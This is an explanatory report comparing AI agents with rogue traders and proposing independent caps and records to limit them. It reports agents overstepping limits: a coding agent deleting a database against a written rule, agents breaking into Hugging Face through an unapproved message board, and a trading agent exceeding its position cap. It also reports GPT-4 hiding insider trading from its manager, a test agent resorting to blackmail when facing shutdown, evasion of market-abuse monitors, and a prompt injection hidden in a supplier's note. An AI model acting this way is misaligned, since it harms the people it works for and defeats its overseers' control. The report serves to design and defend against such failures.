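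ICAEW also describes a disputed case. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, had disrupted part of Amazon's cloud service for 13 hours in December 2025, after an engineer let it fix a problem by itself without the necessary permissions. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured access role, which could have led to the same failure with any tool or a manual change. If Amazon is right, people's mistake was giving the agent the wrong access.

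### A trading test in which every alert was an error

Simulations let researchers count breaches without waiting for real ones. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 through 1,680 simulated 12-minute trading sessions. Once a minute, the model saw the current offers to buy and sell, its own open orders and its completed trades, and could place new orders. In half of the sessions, it had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In the other half, it had to offer to buy and sell at the same time while holding no more than 30 lots in either direction.

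A monitoring program looked for signs of market abuse, including trading with oneself and spoofing, in which a trader displays large orders to move the price, trades on the other side and then cancels them. Neither model triggered an alert when it was only buying. When the models both bought and sold, every alert came from an agent's new order matching its own earlier one. With no check in place and no reminder about conduct, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions. Haiku did it in 3 of 240 sessions without a check.

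These look like errors, since an agent gains nothing by buying from itself. Leeson also put Barings on both sides of his cross trades, but he did so to move a false profit from one account to another. The simulated agents had one account each and no results to falsify. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design spoofing orders that would escape the monitoring, it refused in all 240 rounds.

A one-sentence reminder about conduct cut the number of Sonnet's sessions with an alert from 10 out of 30 to 2 out of 30. It had no measurable benefit for Haiku, which rarely made the mistake, and it reduced Haiku's completed trades by about a fifth.

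### When a check silences the alarm

Nandi and colleagues then added checks that refused any order that would trade with another of the agent's own orders. The alerts fell to zero, but the checks refused 16 such orders from Sonnet, so the model was still making the mistake.

The same thing happens with checks on size. Suppose other traders usually offer 10 lots at the best price. The check caps the agent's displayed orders on one side at twice that amount, or 20 lots, and the alarm goes off at three times that amount, or 30 lots. If an agent submits six orders of 10 lots, the check accepts two and refuses four, so the displayed total stays below the alarm's threshold. Nandi and colleagues proved that such an alarm can never go off while the check's cap is below the alarm's threshold. They also tested this with a scripted trader that split its orders in this way. The alarm for combined orders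 went off in all 40 sessions without the check and in none with it.

An agent that never tried to exceed its limit and one that tried every minute can therefore both have an alarm count of zero. Only the record of refused orders shows the difference. The count can also be zero because someone has learned to avoid the alarm. Nandi and colleagues used a search program to look for spoofing patterns that raised no alert. In one setting, chosen as a stress test, it found a pattern that kept 81 percent of the gain from a simple spoofing script.

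The checks that ended Sonnet's alerts also reduced its completed trades by about 15 percent. Of the 89 refused orders, 63 broke a rule against quoting at too many prices, which had nothing to do with Sonnet trading against itself.

The experiment provides little evidence about slower kinds of misconduct. Each session lasted 12 minutes, so no agent had to report to a superior or faced a loss that had built up over days. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning and ran Sonnet in only 240 sessions.

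### Limits that did not hold

The longest documented breach of a numerical limit occurred at the AI trading company Hygentra. Naja and colleagues report that, in the one run that broke its cap of five open positions, the agent reached seven and stayed above five for 28 days, from 19 February to 18 March. The cap was in the agent's prompt, and the program that carried out the trades evidently did not refuse the sixth position. The trades were simulated, and the excess was visible in the log throughout, so it was not concealed. It is unclear from the log whether the breach was error or overreach. This agent had the best results of the four, and managers at UBS and Société Générale found profitable breaches easiest to excuse.

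Hygentra's log also contains 165 positions, about 6 percent of all trades, in two cryptocurrencies that were not on the agents' declared list of 12 instruments. None of the company's five tests of rule-following covers this, so an agent could pass all five while trading outside its mandate.

Sometimes the mandate contradicts itself. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two larger fleets that their own laboratory built. Users in both fleets set sliders for preferences such as trading frequency and wrote a strategy in their own words. In the first fleet, where 3,505 accounts traded users' real money for 21 days, the slider prevailed. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded on only 3.95 percent of their turns when users had written insistent instructions, compared with 1.51 percent otherwise. In the second fleet, which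 mostly traded simulated money from June to August 2026, the written strategy routinely overrode the slider, and agents traded far more often than the setting allowed.

This breaches the slider setting, which users took for a commitment, but it is hardly overreach, since the user had given both instructions. Barton and colleagues conclude that the system's designers decide which instruction takes precedence, whether or not they have thought about it.

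A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's database in nine seconds while the founder, Jeremy Crane, was watching. The agent, Cursor running on a Claude model, had a clear written rule against destructive commands. When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, it quoted the rule and replied that it had "violated every principle" it had been given, according to ICAEW. This was overreach if the agent deleted the data to get on with its work. Its explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such an explanation only when someone asks. But the agent did admit breaking the rule, whereas a trader with something to hide would have offered an excuse.

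### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious case of overreach occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

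METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was meant mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

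This resembles the trader cases in two ways. The agents went outside their bounds to improve the number they would be judged on, as Leeson did when he moved false profits into the accounts that London watched. The victim also knew about the attack before the agents' operator had traced it, much as the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka knew the size of Leeson's positions when his managers did not.

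The message board is harder to classify. The agents used a channel that their operator had not provided, which hid their cooperation for a time. But the messages survived and METR could count them, whereas Leeson's staff shredded his statements and Kerviel deleted his false entries before anyone checked them. An unapproved channel can help agents hide what they do, but it does not by itself falsify the operator's records.

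In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Reuters was relaying a report by The Wall Street Journal, so the public evidence is second-hand. The test results suggest overreach, although an agent may also leave its scope by mistake. OpenAI found the problem before the release, but it is less clear how often it happened and how much harm it might have done.

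### Whose authority? The bank accounts

In October 2026 Axios reported that large American banks had found AI agents working inside customers' accounts without the banks' approval. Most of these agents stayed within their users' authority. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords, which broke the banks' terms of service, and the agents largely followed the customers' instructions. In such cases the customer commits the breach, as a trader would by lending a colleague a login.

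Axios also found evidence of actions customers had not authorized. In one example, an agent phoned a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder, which would be mild overreach. The evidence comes largely from unnamed officials, and Morgan Stanley has denied seeing any rogue agents on its platforms. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, argued that most of the activity was customers sharing their credentials and that none of it amounted to a cyberattack.

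A bank can't easily tell from its own records whether an agent has exceeded its authority. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that one senior official told Axios that banks struggle to distinguish an agent a customer has authorized from one that has gone rogue. Both log in with valid credentials. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report* reports that in some cases the bank's system stopped a transaction even though the customer had shared the password and the payment might have been legal.

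Several banks have since blocked the agents. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by the main agents each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. That is a small number for a firm of its size, and Schwab's chief executive thinks few people use agents for their finances yet.

Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that by November JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Ally Bank were warning customers that they might have to pay for an agent's mistakes. Citi changed its user agreement to make customers responsible for the actions of any agent they authorize. Such terms do not automatically override federal consumer protection law, which may cover some unauthorized electronic payments. The outcome of a dispute could then depend on whether the agent stayed within the customer's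 instructions, which the bank cannot see.

### Do agents raise their stakes after losing?

Leeson's hidden positions at Barings grew partly because he bet more as he lost more. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested whether language models do the same. They gave six models $100 each and a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake in 30 percent of rounds, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average and the best choice was not to play. In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model could choose any stake from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each version.

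Depending on the model, the bankruptcy rate was 0 to 3.1 percent of games with fixed stakes and 5 to 72 percent when the models chose their own stakes. Larger bets alone could explain part of the difference, so Lee and colleagues also ran a test in which the models either always bet a given maximum or could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over the three models in this test, letting them choose still led to more bankruptcies at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

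A further experiment with one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, separated the freedoms that come with choosing a stake:

| Rule for the stake | Games that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game sets it at $70 every round | 2% |
| The model chooses once, up to $70, and must keep to it | 5% |
| The model chooses again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model chooses again every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

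Lee and colleagues attribute the jump to the model's choice after a loss. Arithmetic may also explain part of it. A player who loses $70 of $100 can't afford a second $70 bet, so a fixed stake of that size gives the player less chance to keep playing and go broke.

Asking the models to set their own profit goals had a similar effect in a second game, in which every investment lost money on average. The bankruptcy rate rose from about 19 to about 36 percent, and in nearly half of these games the model raised its target while playing. Simply telling the models to maximise the reward made no difference in this game.

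The models behaved recklessly, but they stayed within the stakes that the game allowed and hid nothing, so this was not a breach. All six were small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents that companies use now.

Evidence from trading agents points the other way, but it has gaps. In the second fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, the user's risk slider largely determined how much agents borrowed to trade, and recent gains or losses mattered far less. In a test by Naja and colleagues, Hygentra's agents did not take more risk after losses either. But the test measures how far the price may move before the agent exits the trade, not how much money it has staked, so an agent that doubled its stake after every loss would pass.

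Barton and colleagues' agents took risks that were unwise for another reason. Their median borrowing was five times their own stake, whether markets were calm or volatile. The laboratory also tried to make agents calculate, before each trade, how far the price had to move for the exchange to close the position by force. They did so 45 percent of the time and traded at the same size anyway. The exchange forcibly closed 5.8 percent of the positions that came with this calculation, compared with 1.2 percent of the others. The laboratory took this to mean that stating the danger was a sign of aggressive trading and did not restrain it.

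### False reports

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio for a firm that badly needed better results. A colleague gave the model a tip about an unannounced merger. The model knew that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often bought the shares anyway. Although nobody had told it to lie, it then gave its manager a different reason for the purchase, and it usually kept to the false story when the manager asked directly.

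In that experiment, the agent overreached in pursuit of a target and then gave a false reason for the trade, which is the closest match to what the traders did. The experiment covers only one trade and the conversation after it, and the firm's record of its holdings remained correct. Leeson and Kerviel also gave false reasons, but their banks misjudged the danger because the banks' books showed the wrong positions.

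Later models have misbehaved in other simulations. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic placed an agent in an invented company, where the agent read in a manager's e-mails that it might be shut down and that the manager was having an affair. The agent resorted to blackmail, as ICAEW recounts. It overreached, but it made its threat openly, whereas rogue traders concealed their breaches.

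Sonnet 5.5's refusals in the spoofing test may not be an improvement on GPT-4, because the two tests were not equivalent. Nandi and colleagues openly asked Sonnet for a scheme to deceive the monitors, a request that a model can easily recognize as improper. GPT-4 had an ordinary job, a worried manager and tempting inside information. Sonnet had an ordinary trading job in other sessions, but there it had no inside information and nobody to report to.

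### How large could an agent's loss become?

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 systems that let AI agents trade options, including eight provided by brokers. They scored each system's documented safeguards, so their results show what an agent could do, not what any agent has done.

- Of the 22 systems that can place orders, ten enforce a limit outside the model before the trade. Only four calculate and enforce a maximum loss.
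- Seventeen of the 26 can trade without a person having to approve anything.
- Thirteen of the 26 can reach a loss with no upper bound, and these include six of the eight broker systems.

A small change to an options order can greatly change its risk. Suppose an agent sells a put, which obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the buyer chooses, and buys another put that lets it sell 100 shares at $95 each. The two together bring in $100. If the shares become worthless, the agent loses the $500 difference between the two prices, less the $100 it received, or $400. If it leaves out the second put, it could lose $9,900, about 25 times as much, on the same view of the market. The agent could leave it out by mistake, or because it read misleading text that someone else wrote for it. None of the 26 systems checks where its text comes from or compares its market data with a second source.

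Many of the programs that Wang and Saxena found have few users. Of the 215 public projects that met their criteria, 129 appeared in the two weeks around one programming contest, and 161 had no "stars", the hosting site's mark of approval. The broker systems matter more because they reach ordinary customers, although the broker may also restrict which options a customer can sell.

### What has not been shown

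| Case | Bound crossed | Kind | How it came to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro at Amazon, December 2025 | Disputed | Disputed | Newspaper report | 13 hours' disruption, public after about two months |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | The small sum it meant to give | Error | The bot's own post | Almost at once |
| Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Instruction to ask first | Error | She was watching | During the deletion |
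| Hygentra's agent, February to March 2026 | Cap of five positions | Unclear | The company's trade log | The excess lasted 28 days |
| PocketOS, reported by June 2026 | Written ban on destructive commands | Overreach | The founder was watching | Nine seconds |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation of the test | Overreach | The victim disclosed it | Five days from the start, nine until OpenAI traced its agents |
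| Bank accounts, October 2026 | Banks' terms, and sometimes the customer's wishes | Mostly the customer's breach, some overreach | The banks noticed the activity | Not public |

No agent in these cases kept up a false record so that its breach could continue. Hygentra's excess lasted four weeks, but in full view. Hugging Face's attackers were many and fast, but they were not adding to a hidden loss. The slot-machine players raised their stakes without hiding anything, and GPT-4 lied about only one trade. Each part of what ruined Barings has appeared in some agent, mostly in simulations, but no case has combined them all.

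An agent that deletes a database will probably be noticed quickly, but one that slightly misstates its holdings every evening might not be. The traders' histories suggest that the lack of a known case of this second kind proves little so far. Kerviel escaped detection for about two years and seven months, and Iguchi for about 11 years. Robinhood began letting customers' AI agents trade shares in May 2026. If one of those agents had started hiding a position that month and went undetected for as long as Kerviel, it would be discovered around December 2028.

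## What would a trading limit for an AI agent count?

An exchange can confirm the size of a futures position, but no single number covers everything an AI agent may do, such as spending money, opening accounts, deleting files and writing to strangers. McCallum, who compared rogue agents with rogue traders, expects the companies that learn the deeper lessons of Wall Street's computerization to do best with AI. Leeson and Kerviel got past their limits because their banks measured positions with records that the traders could alter. A company that wants to cap an agent should therefore first ask who else keeps a record of what it is capping.

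### Six quantities and their records

The caps below are invented ones for an agent that buys supplies for a small company.

| Quantity | Possible cap | Who keeps an independent record |
|---|---|---|
| Money committed | $2,000 outstanding | The bank for payments, the suppliers for unpaid orders |
| Orders outstanding | Five | The suppliers |
| Irreversible actions | None without approval | The system on which the agent acts, if it keeps a log |
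| Outside accounts and credentials | Three supplier logins | The company's login system, or the outside service |
| Computing power | $50 a day | The cloud provider |
| Messages to outsiders | 30 a day, to listed addresses | The company's mail server |

Money has the best outside records, but bank records are late and incomplete. If the agent signs a 12-month software contract at $150 a month, the company owes $1,800, but the bank shows only a $150 payment in the first month. Only the supplier has a record of the full amount. To record it too, the company can require the agent to place every order through a purchasing system that logs the whole commitment at once. Staff can then compare the log with suppliers' invoices.

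A cap on the number of open orders catches faults that a money cap misses. An agent that orders the same $4 sample 400 times spends only $1,600, but it would hit a cap of five open orders almost immediately.

The sensible cap on irreversible actions is zero unless a person approves them, because even one may be too many. The PocketOS agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, and a spending cap would not have slowed it down. Staff can restore a deleted file if they have a backup that the agent can't reach. A customer can often dispute a card payment but usually can't reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. The company should decide in advance which of the agent's actions are irreversible and not leave that to the agent, since an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy would also classify the deletion as harmless.

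The company's login system lists the accounts the company gave the agent, but not those the agent opened elsewhere. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published draft guidance for financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which recommends giving each agent its own identifier. The guidance also describes a scenario from a library that British financial firms use for testing, in which an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts for theft and fraud. A cap on accounts would have to count new ones like these. If the agent signs up for outside services with a company e-mail address, the confirmation messages at least pass through the company's mail server.

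Cloud providers meter computing power closely, but their budget alerts usually only warn the customer. A quota on the number of machines an agent may run is a hard limit. It also limits the agent's other activities, because an agent that can start more machines may be able to run more copies of itself.

The number of recipients matters more than the number of messages, since one e-mail can reach 5,000 people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a message board that their operator had not provided, so a mail server, which counts only e-mail, would have recorded none of their messages. A message cap therefore works only if the network blocks every channel the company doesn't count.

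Banks can combine very different positions into one VaR figure because they have long records of how prices move. Nobody has a comparable history of agents' mistakes, so a company has no good way to combine the harm from a deleted file and a late invoice into one figure. It has to keep separate caps and accept that an agent may do harm while staying well below each of them.

### A $2,000 limit, worked through

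Suppose the company lets its agent have up to $2,000 in orders outstanding. A separate program counts each order toward that limit from the moment the agent submits it. The order stops counting when an employee has checked the delivery against the invoice, or when the bank's record shows a refund.

1. The agent orders chairs for $900. The count is $900, and the order goes out.
2. It orders a printer for $800. The count is $1,700, and the order goes out.
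3. It orders a desk for $700. The total would be $2,400, so the program refuses the order and leaves the count at $1,700.
4. The agent reports that it has returned the chairs and received a $900 refund. The bank's record shows no such payment, so the count stays at $1,700. The agent tries the desk again, and the program refuses again.
5. The $900 arrives at the bank, and the count falls to $800. The agent orders the desk, which brings the count to $1,500.

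If the supplier keeps 10 percent as a restocking fee, the bank receives only $810 in the last step, and the count falls to $890 instead of $800.

Other ways of counting would have allowed the desk at the fourth step. The table assumes that the refund never took place and that the bank has so far paid only for the chairs.

| What the limit counts | Count before the desk | Order for the desk | What the company has then committed |
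|---|---|---|---|
| Every order, until an outside record clears it | $1,700 | Refused | $1,700 |
| Payments that have left the bank | $900 | Accepted | $2,400 |
| Orders minus the refunds that the agent reports | $800 | Accepted | $2,400 |
| The agent's own total, after a restart erased its memory | $0 | Accepted | $2,400 |

A count that subtracts reported refunds has the same flaw as the net limit on Kerviel's desk. If the agent ordered $900 of goods 50 times and reported a refund each time, the count would be zero while the company owed $45,000. The count would be the same whether the agent lied or misread the supplier's acknowledgement of each refund request as confirmation of payment.

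A count that relies on the agent's memory can be wrong even if the agent never makes a false report. Lobstar Wilde lost track of its own holdings when its session reset, according to its developer. If a purchasing agent's total returns to zero after each restart, its $2,000 limit becomes a limit per session.

A cap on outstanding orders doesn't cap spending over time. If the cap is $2,000 and employees check every delivery on the day of the order, the agent can spend $2,000 a day, or $40,000 in a month with 20 working days. The company also needs a monthly cap, for the same reason that Société Générale needed a limit on positions that traders opened and closed within the day.

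Under the strict count, even an honest agent has to wait for refunds, which often take several days. If the company in the example needs the desk sooner, an employee can call the supplier to confirm the return, or raise the cap to $2,400 for that one order.

### Design rules from the trading cases

The example follows several rules that the banks learned at great expense:

1. Count gross. A purchase and a refund should both leave the limit no looser until an outside record confirms that they cancel.
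2. Count pending commitments at their full value from the moment the agent makes them. A contract for a year counts as a year's payments.
3. Measure continuously. Leeson brought account 88888 to zero at the end of the month, and Kerviel removed false entries before each check. An agent that opens and closes orders between two daily checks would escape them too, even if it had no idea when they took place.
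4. Keep the counter and the cap out of the agent's reach. It should be able to ask for an order but have no permission to change the count, the cap or the program that compares them.
5. Add up all copies of the agent, along with any other agents it starts.
6. Let only another party raise the cap, preferably someone whose own results don't depend on the agent's work, and let every increase expire. At JPMorgan, managers raised a VaR limit while a portfolio was already over it.

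Hygentra's trading agent shows why the fourth rule matters. Its cap of five positions was in its instructions, and it held more than five for 28 days. Other text that an agent reads can also override its instructions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final guidance in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents. The testers could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The test provides little evidence of how often this happens in normal use. But a purchasing system that refuses orders over the cap would still enforce it if a manipulated agent ignored its instructions.

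Copies of an agent that share a limit can exceed it together if they make requests at the same moment. Suppose the limit is $2,000, the count is $1,300, and two copies each ask to spend $700. If the program checks both requests before it records either, it will approve both, because each seems to bring the total to exactly $2,000. The company will then have committed $2,700. The program has to reserve the money for one request before it considers the next.

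A hard cap can also leave a job half done. An agent arranging a trip might buy a $1,200 flight and then have its $900 hotel booking refused, leaving the company with a flight it may not be able to use. Citigroup had a similar problem when only one side of a matched trade went through. The agent can avoid this by requesting the whole $2,100 before it buys anything.

Staff should also read the list of refused orders, because, as in the experiments by Nandi and colleagues, a count of breaches doesn't show how often an agent tried to exceed its limit. In the example, the agent's second attempt to buy the desk looks harmless, since it believed it had a refund. If it had instead split the desk into orders of $300 and $400, the program would have accepted the first and refused the second. The cap would have held, but the company would have learned from the list that its agent looks for ways around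 a refusal.

### What the FSB proposed and what it kept

The FSB's June draft offers financial firms a menu of 12 practices. For agents that make financial transactions, it lists approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value, audit trails, and no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment.

Requiring approval above a certain value works like a check on order size. With a threshold of $1,000, all three orders in the worked example would go through without approval, although they add up to $2,400. Forty orders of $950, totaling $38,000, would also go through. A threshold therefore needs to be combined with a cap on the total. It is a hard limit only if the agent can't pay without approval. If the agent can pay by itself and has only been told to ask first, as Summer Yue's e-mail assistant was, the threshold works only as long as the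 agent follows that instruction.

Reviewers can also approve an agent's recommendations too easily. The draft advises firms to investigate reviewers who always accept recommendations without changes, and to reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. It also suggests that the staff who designed an agent should not monitor it. UBS's operations staff had an incentive against careful review because they were supposed to help traders clear discrepancies quickly.

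The draft's kill switch lets a firm shut an agent down, which the draft notes firms can already do with algorithmic trading, and also move the agent gradually from working alone to working under human control. Combined with a cap, this would work something like the advisory limits that banks set at 75 percent of the full amount. The purchasing agent would work alone up to $1,500 and then need approval for each order, up to the hard limit of $2,000. The printer would have needed approval, because buying it brought the count to $1,700.

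The draft recommends monitoring which tools and data an agent uses, to catch harm that a spending cap would miss. An agent that searches databases it doesn't need for its task may be moving beyond its mandate. This monitoring happens after the fact, so it can only provide a warning. The draft accepts that AI may have to do some of it, and The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* links this to the limits of human review as agents multiply. A spending counter doesn't need AI because it only adds and compares numbers, but judging whether a database search fits the task may require another model.

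The draft suggested that firms with many agents adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed this suggestion from the final version, published on 15 October 2026. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB instead tells firms to recognize that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also calls for closer oversight of riskier uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent should seek a person's approval.

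The case for caps is nearly as strong without the phrase. A spending cap works the same way on a person, a language model or a faulty order router, so using one doesn't require a theory of how the agent reasons. The phrase would have mattered more for controls that depend on a person's career, such as pay and dismissal.

The final text also warns that an agent's abilities may change when it receives new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Caps can therefore become outdated even if no one changes them. If the company gives its purchasing agent a tool for signing leases, the counter has to include leases before the tool goes live.

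The final version of the FSB's practices is still voluntary for banks. When it released the draft, the FSB (2026) said that it did not intend the practices as an international standard and had not written them for the recent risks from the most advanced models, though some would also help with those. The industry association GFMA (2026) asked it to keep the practices from becoming prescriptive. The law firm Linklaters pointed out that supervisors may over time use them to judge whether firms meet their existing duties.

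### Kill switches for a whole market

In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank conference on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) considered what happens if many agents go wrong together. A news report carried by Euronext quotes her as saying that having a person check every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic".

A rough calculation supports her. Suppose a bank runs 200 agents that each take 50 actions a day, and a person needs one minute to check an action. Checking every action would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours each. If hard caps handled the routine actions and only one in 100 needed approval, one person could check those in less than two hours.

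Breeden raised the idea of circuit breakers or kill switches that could "limit or stop trading market-wide", according to a Times report relayed by the business group AGCC. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is only exploring this. European rules already require each firm that trades by algorithm to have its own kill switch.

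A market-wide switch would do little for the owner of one agent, for the same reason that an exchange's position limit did not protect Barings. It is triggered when the whole market is in danger, and by then one customer's agent may have spent all the money it could access. It would also stop people from selling what an agent had wrongly bought. Like any kill switch, it leaves existing commitments in place, so if the company in the example stopped its agent after the printer, the company would still owe $1,700.

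### Caps that customers can already use

Coinbase lets customers cap both an agent's total capital and the size of each trade. A customer can cap the total more crudely by giving the agent a dedicated account that holds only what the customer is willing to lose. An agent with $500 in its account can lose at most $500, provided that the account can't borrow, sell options or draw on the customer's other money. Those conditions matter because some of the options systems that Wang and Saxena examined allow unlimited losses. The broker or bank keeps the record of the balance, so the agent can't alter it.

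Payment schemes for agents take a different approach. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the customer signs a digital mandate. If the customer is present, the signature covers the exact items and price. If the agent will buy later on its own, the customer signs the conditions in advance, for example that it may buy a concert ticket for no more than $300.

Such a mandate could let the seller notice a breach. Leeson's trading partners couldn't see that his bank had forbidden him to sell options, but a seller who receives a signed mandate can read the price ceiling and refuse an order above it. The mandate could also affect who bears the loss, since a private limit protects the buyer much better if the seller knows about it.

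But each seller sees only its own sale. If an agent used one mandate to buy a $300 ticket from each of two sellers, each sale would look authorized to its seller. Andy Saberi's pork belly contracts were also within the limit at each of his two brokers. Someone who sees both purchases, such as the card issuer, has to add them up or cancel the mandate after its first use.

Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority wants firms to work out how they will recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet it controls. A bank that refused all such payments would have a simple hard limit, but customers could get around it by giving their agents a password, as many already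 do.

| Proposal or product | What it restricts | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval above a set value (FSB draft) | One transaction | Hard if the payment can't proceed without approval, otherwise soft |
| No direct access to payment systems (FSB draft) | Every payment | Hard |
| Fewest possible permissions (FSB draft) | Tools, data and accounts | Hard |
| Audit trails and monitoring (FSB draft) | Nothing until after the action | Soft |
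| Kill switch within a firm (FSB draft) | Later actions | Hard, but only once someone or something triggers it |
| Market-wide kill switch (Breeden) | Trading in a whole market | Not in force, and it would also need a trigger |
| Coinbase's caps | The agent's capital and the size of each trade | Hard if Coinbase refuses the order |
| Signed payment mandate | Price and other conditions | Hard if the seller or card issuer checks it and refuses |

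Customers can test a cap by setting it at $1 and telling the agent to buy something harmless for $2. If the purchase goes through, the cap doesn't prevent overspending and at best warns of it.

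## Where does the comparison with traders fail?

The caps described so far treat an AI agent much like a trader. meelod, who thinks finance has useful lessons for AI, warns against applying them carelessly. An agent can do a wider range of things than a trading program, and its mistakes are harder to interpret because it may use its tools correctly while pursuing the wrong goal. Its behaviour can also change when someone updates the model, so a company may end up running a rather different agent from the one it approved.

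### One leaked file

A bank can measure all of a trader's positions in money, but an agent's actions have no common unit, and separate caps on each kind of action can miss the most harmful one. An agent that sends one file of medical records to the wrong address uses one message and spends nothing, but it may do more harm than one that spends ten times its budget. meelod considers this the strongest argument against using finance as a model, because the harm from a misleading medical summary or a biased hiring decision is slow and diffuse and has no price that could trigger an alarm.

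The company can respond by combining caps with outright prohibitions, as Barings did when it forbade Leeson to sell options in any quantity. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that applies prohibitions first, then lets low-risk actions through, and sends only the rest to a person. Anthropic's programming agent has such a prohibition, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated check reviews the agent's actions and is intended never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to run the command personally or leave the mode in which the check operates.

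A prohibition works only if someone or something recognizes the forbidden act. An option is easy to recognize because the exchange lists it as one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

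Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. If an agent makes a new file out of three others, the monitor assumes the new file may contain anything that was in them. In simulated tests, it detected 89.2 percent of 120 actions that would have broken the user's rules. When the monitor could block actions, the rate of harmful effects for one agent fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent.

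These results are good for a prohibition, but a program that adds up purchases doesn't miss a tenth of the purchases. The objection therefore holds against any single cap on everything an agent does. Prohibitions can cover much of what a cap leaves out, though less reliably.

### Who can write the record?

The exchange recorded every futures contract Leeson bought, whatever he typed into Barings' books. But when an agent reads private messages or copies a database within the company, no counterparty has a record of those actions.

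But an agent can act on other systems only through its tools, so the company can record its use of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and the services it uses, receives each request before it takes effect, and can refuse it. Hossain and colleagues' recorder also logs the agent's requests directly, without relying on the agent's description of them. Société Générale had no comparable record of Kerviel's explanations to his colleagues.

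Such a log may still leave out what a request did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The log also belongs to the company, so it isn't independent the way an exchange's record is. The objection is right that there is no outsider to ask about actions inside a company.

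A more serious worry is that a capable agent might change the records used to measure it. Kerviel could falsify only the records he had access to, which did not include the clearing house's. An agent that is good at breaking into computers may not be limited to what it has permission to change, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face. If it could alter the count of its own spending, the cap on that spending would not work.

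The banks faced a version of this problem, and it comes down to who may write the record:

| Who can write the record | What a false entry takes | Example from trading |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its own reports | A false statement | Leeson signed off his own reconciliations |
| Anyone with access to a shared database, including the agent | A change to the database | A Two Sigma researcher altered the settings of live models |
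| A separate program that the agent has no permission to change | A break-in or a flaw in the program | Société Générale's accountants worked from a copy of the data |
| An outside organization | Deceiving or breaking into that organization | The clearing house collected margin on Kerviel's real positions |

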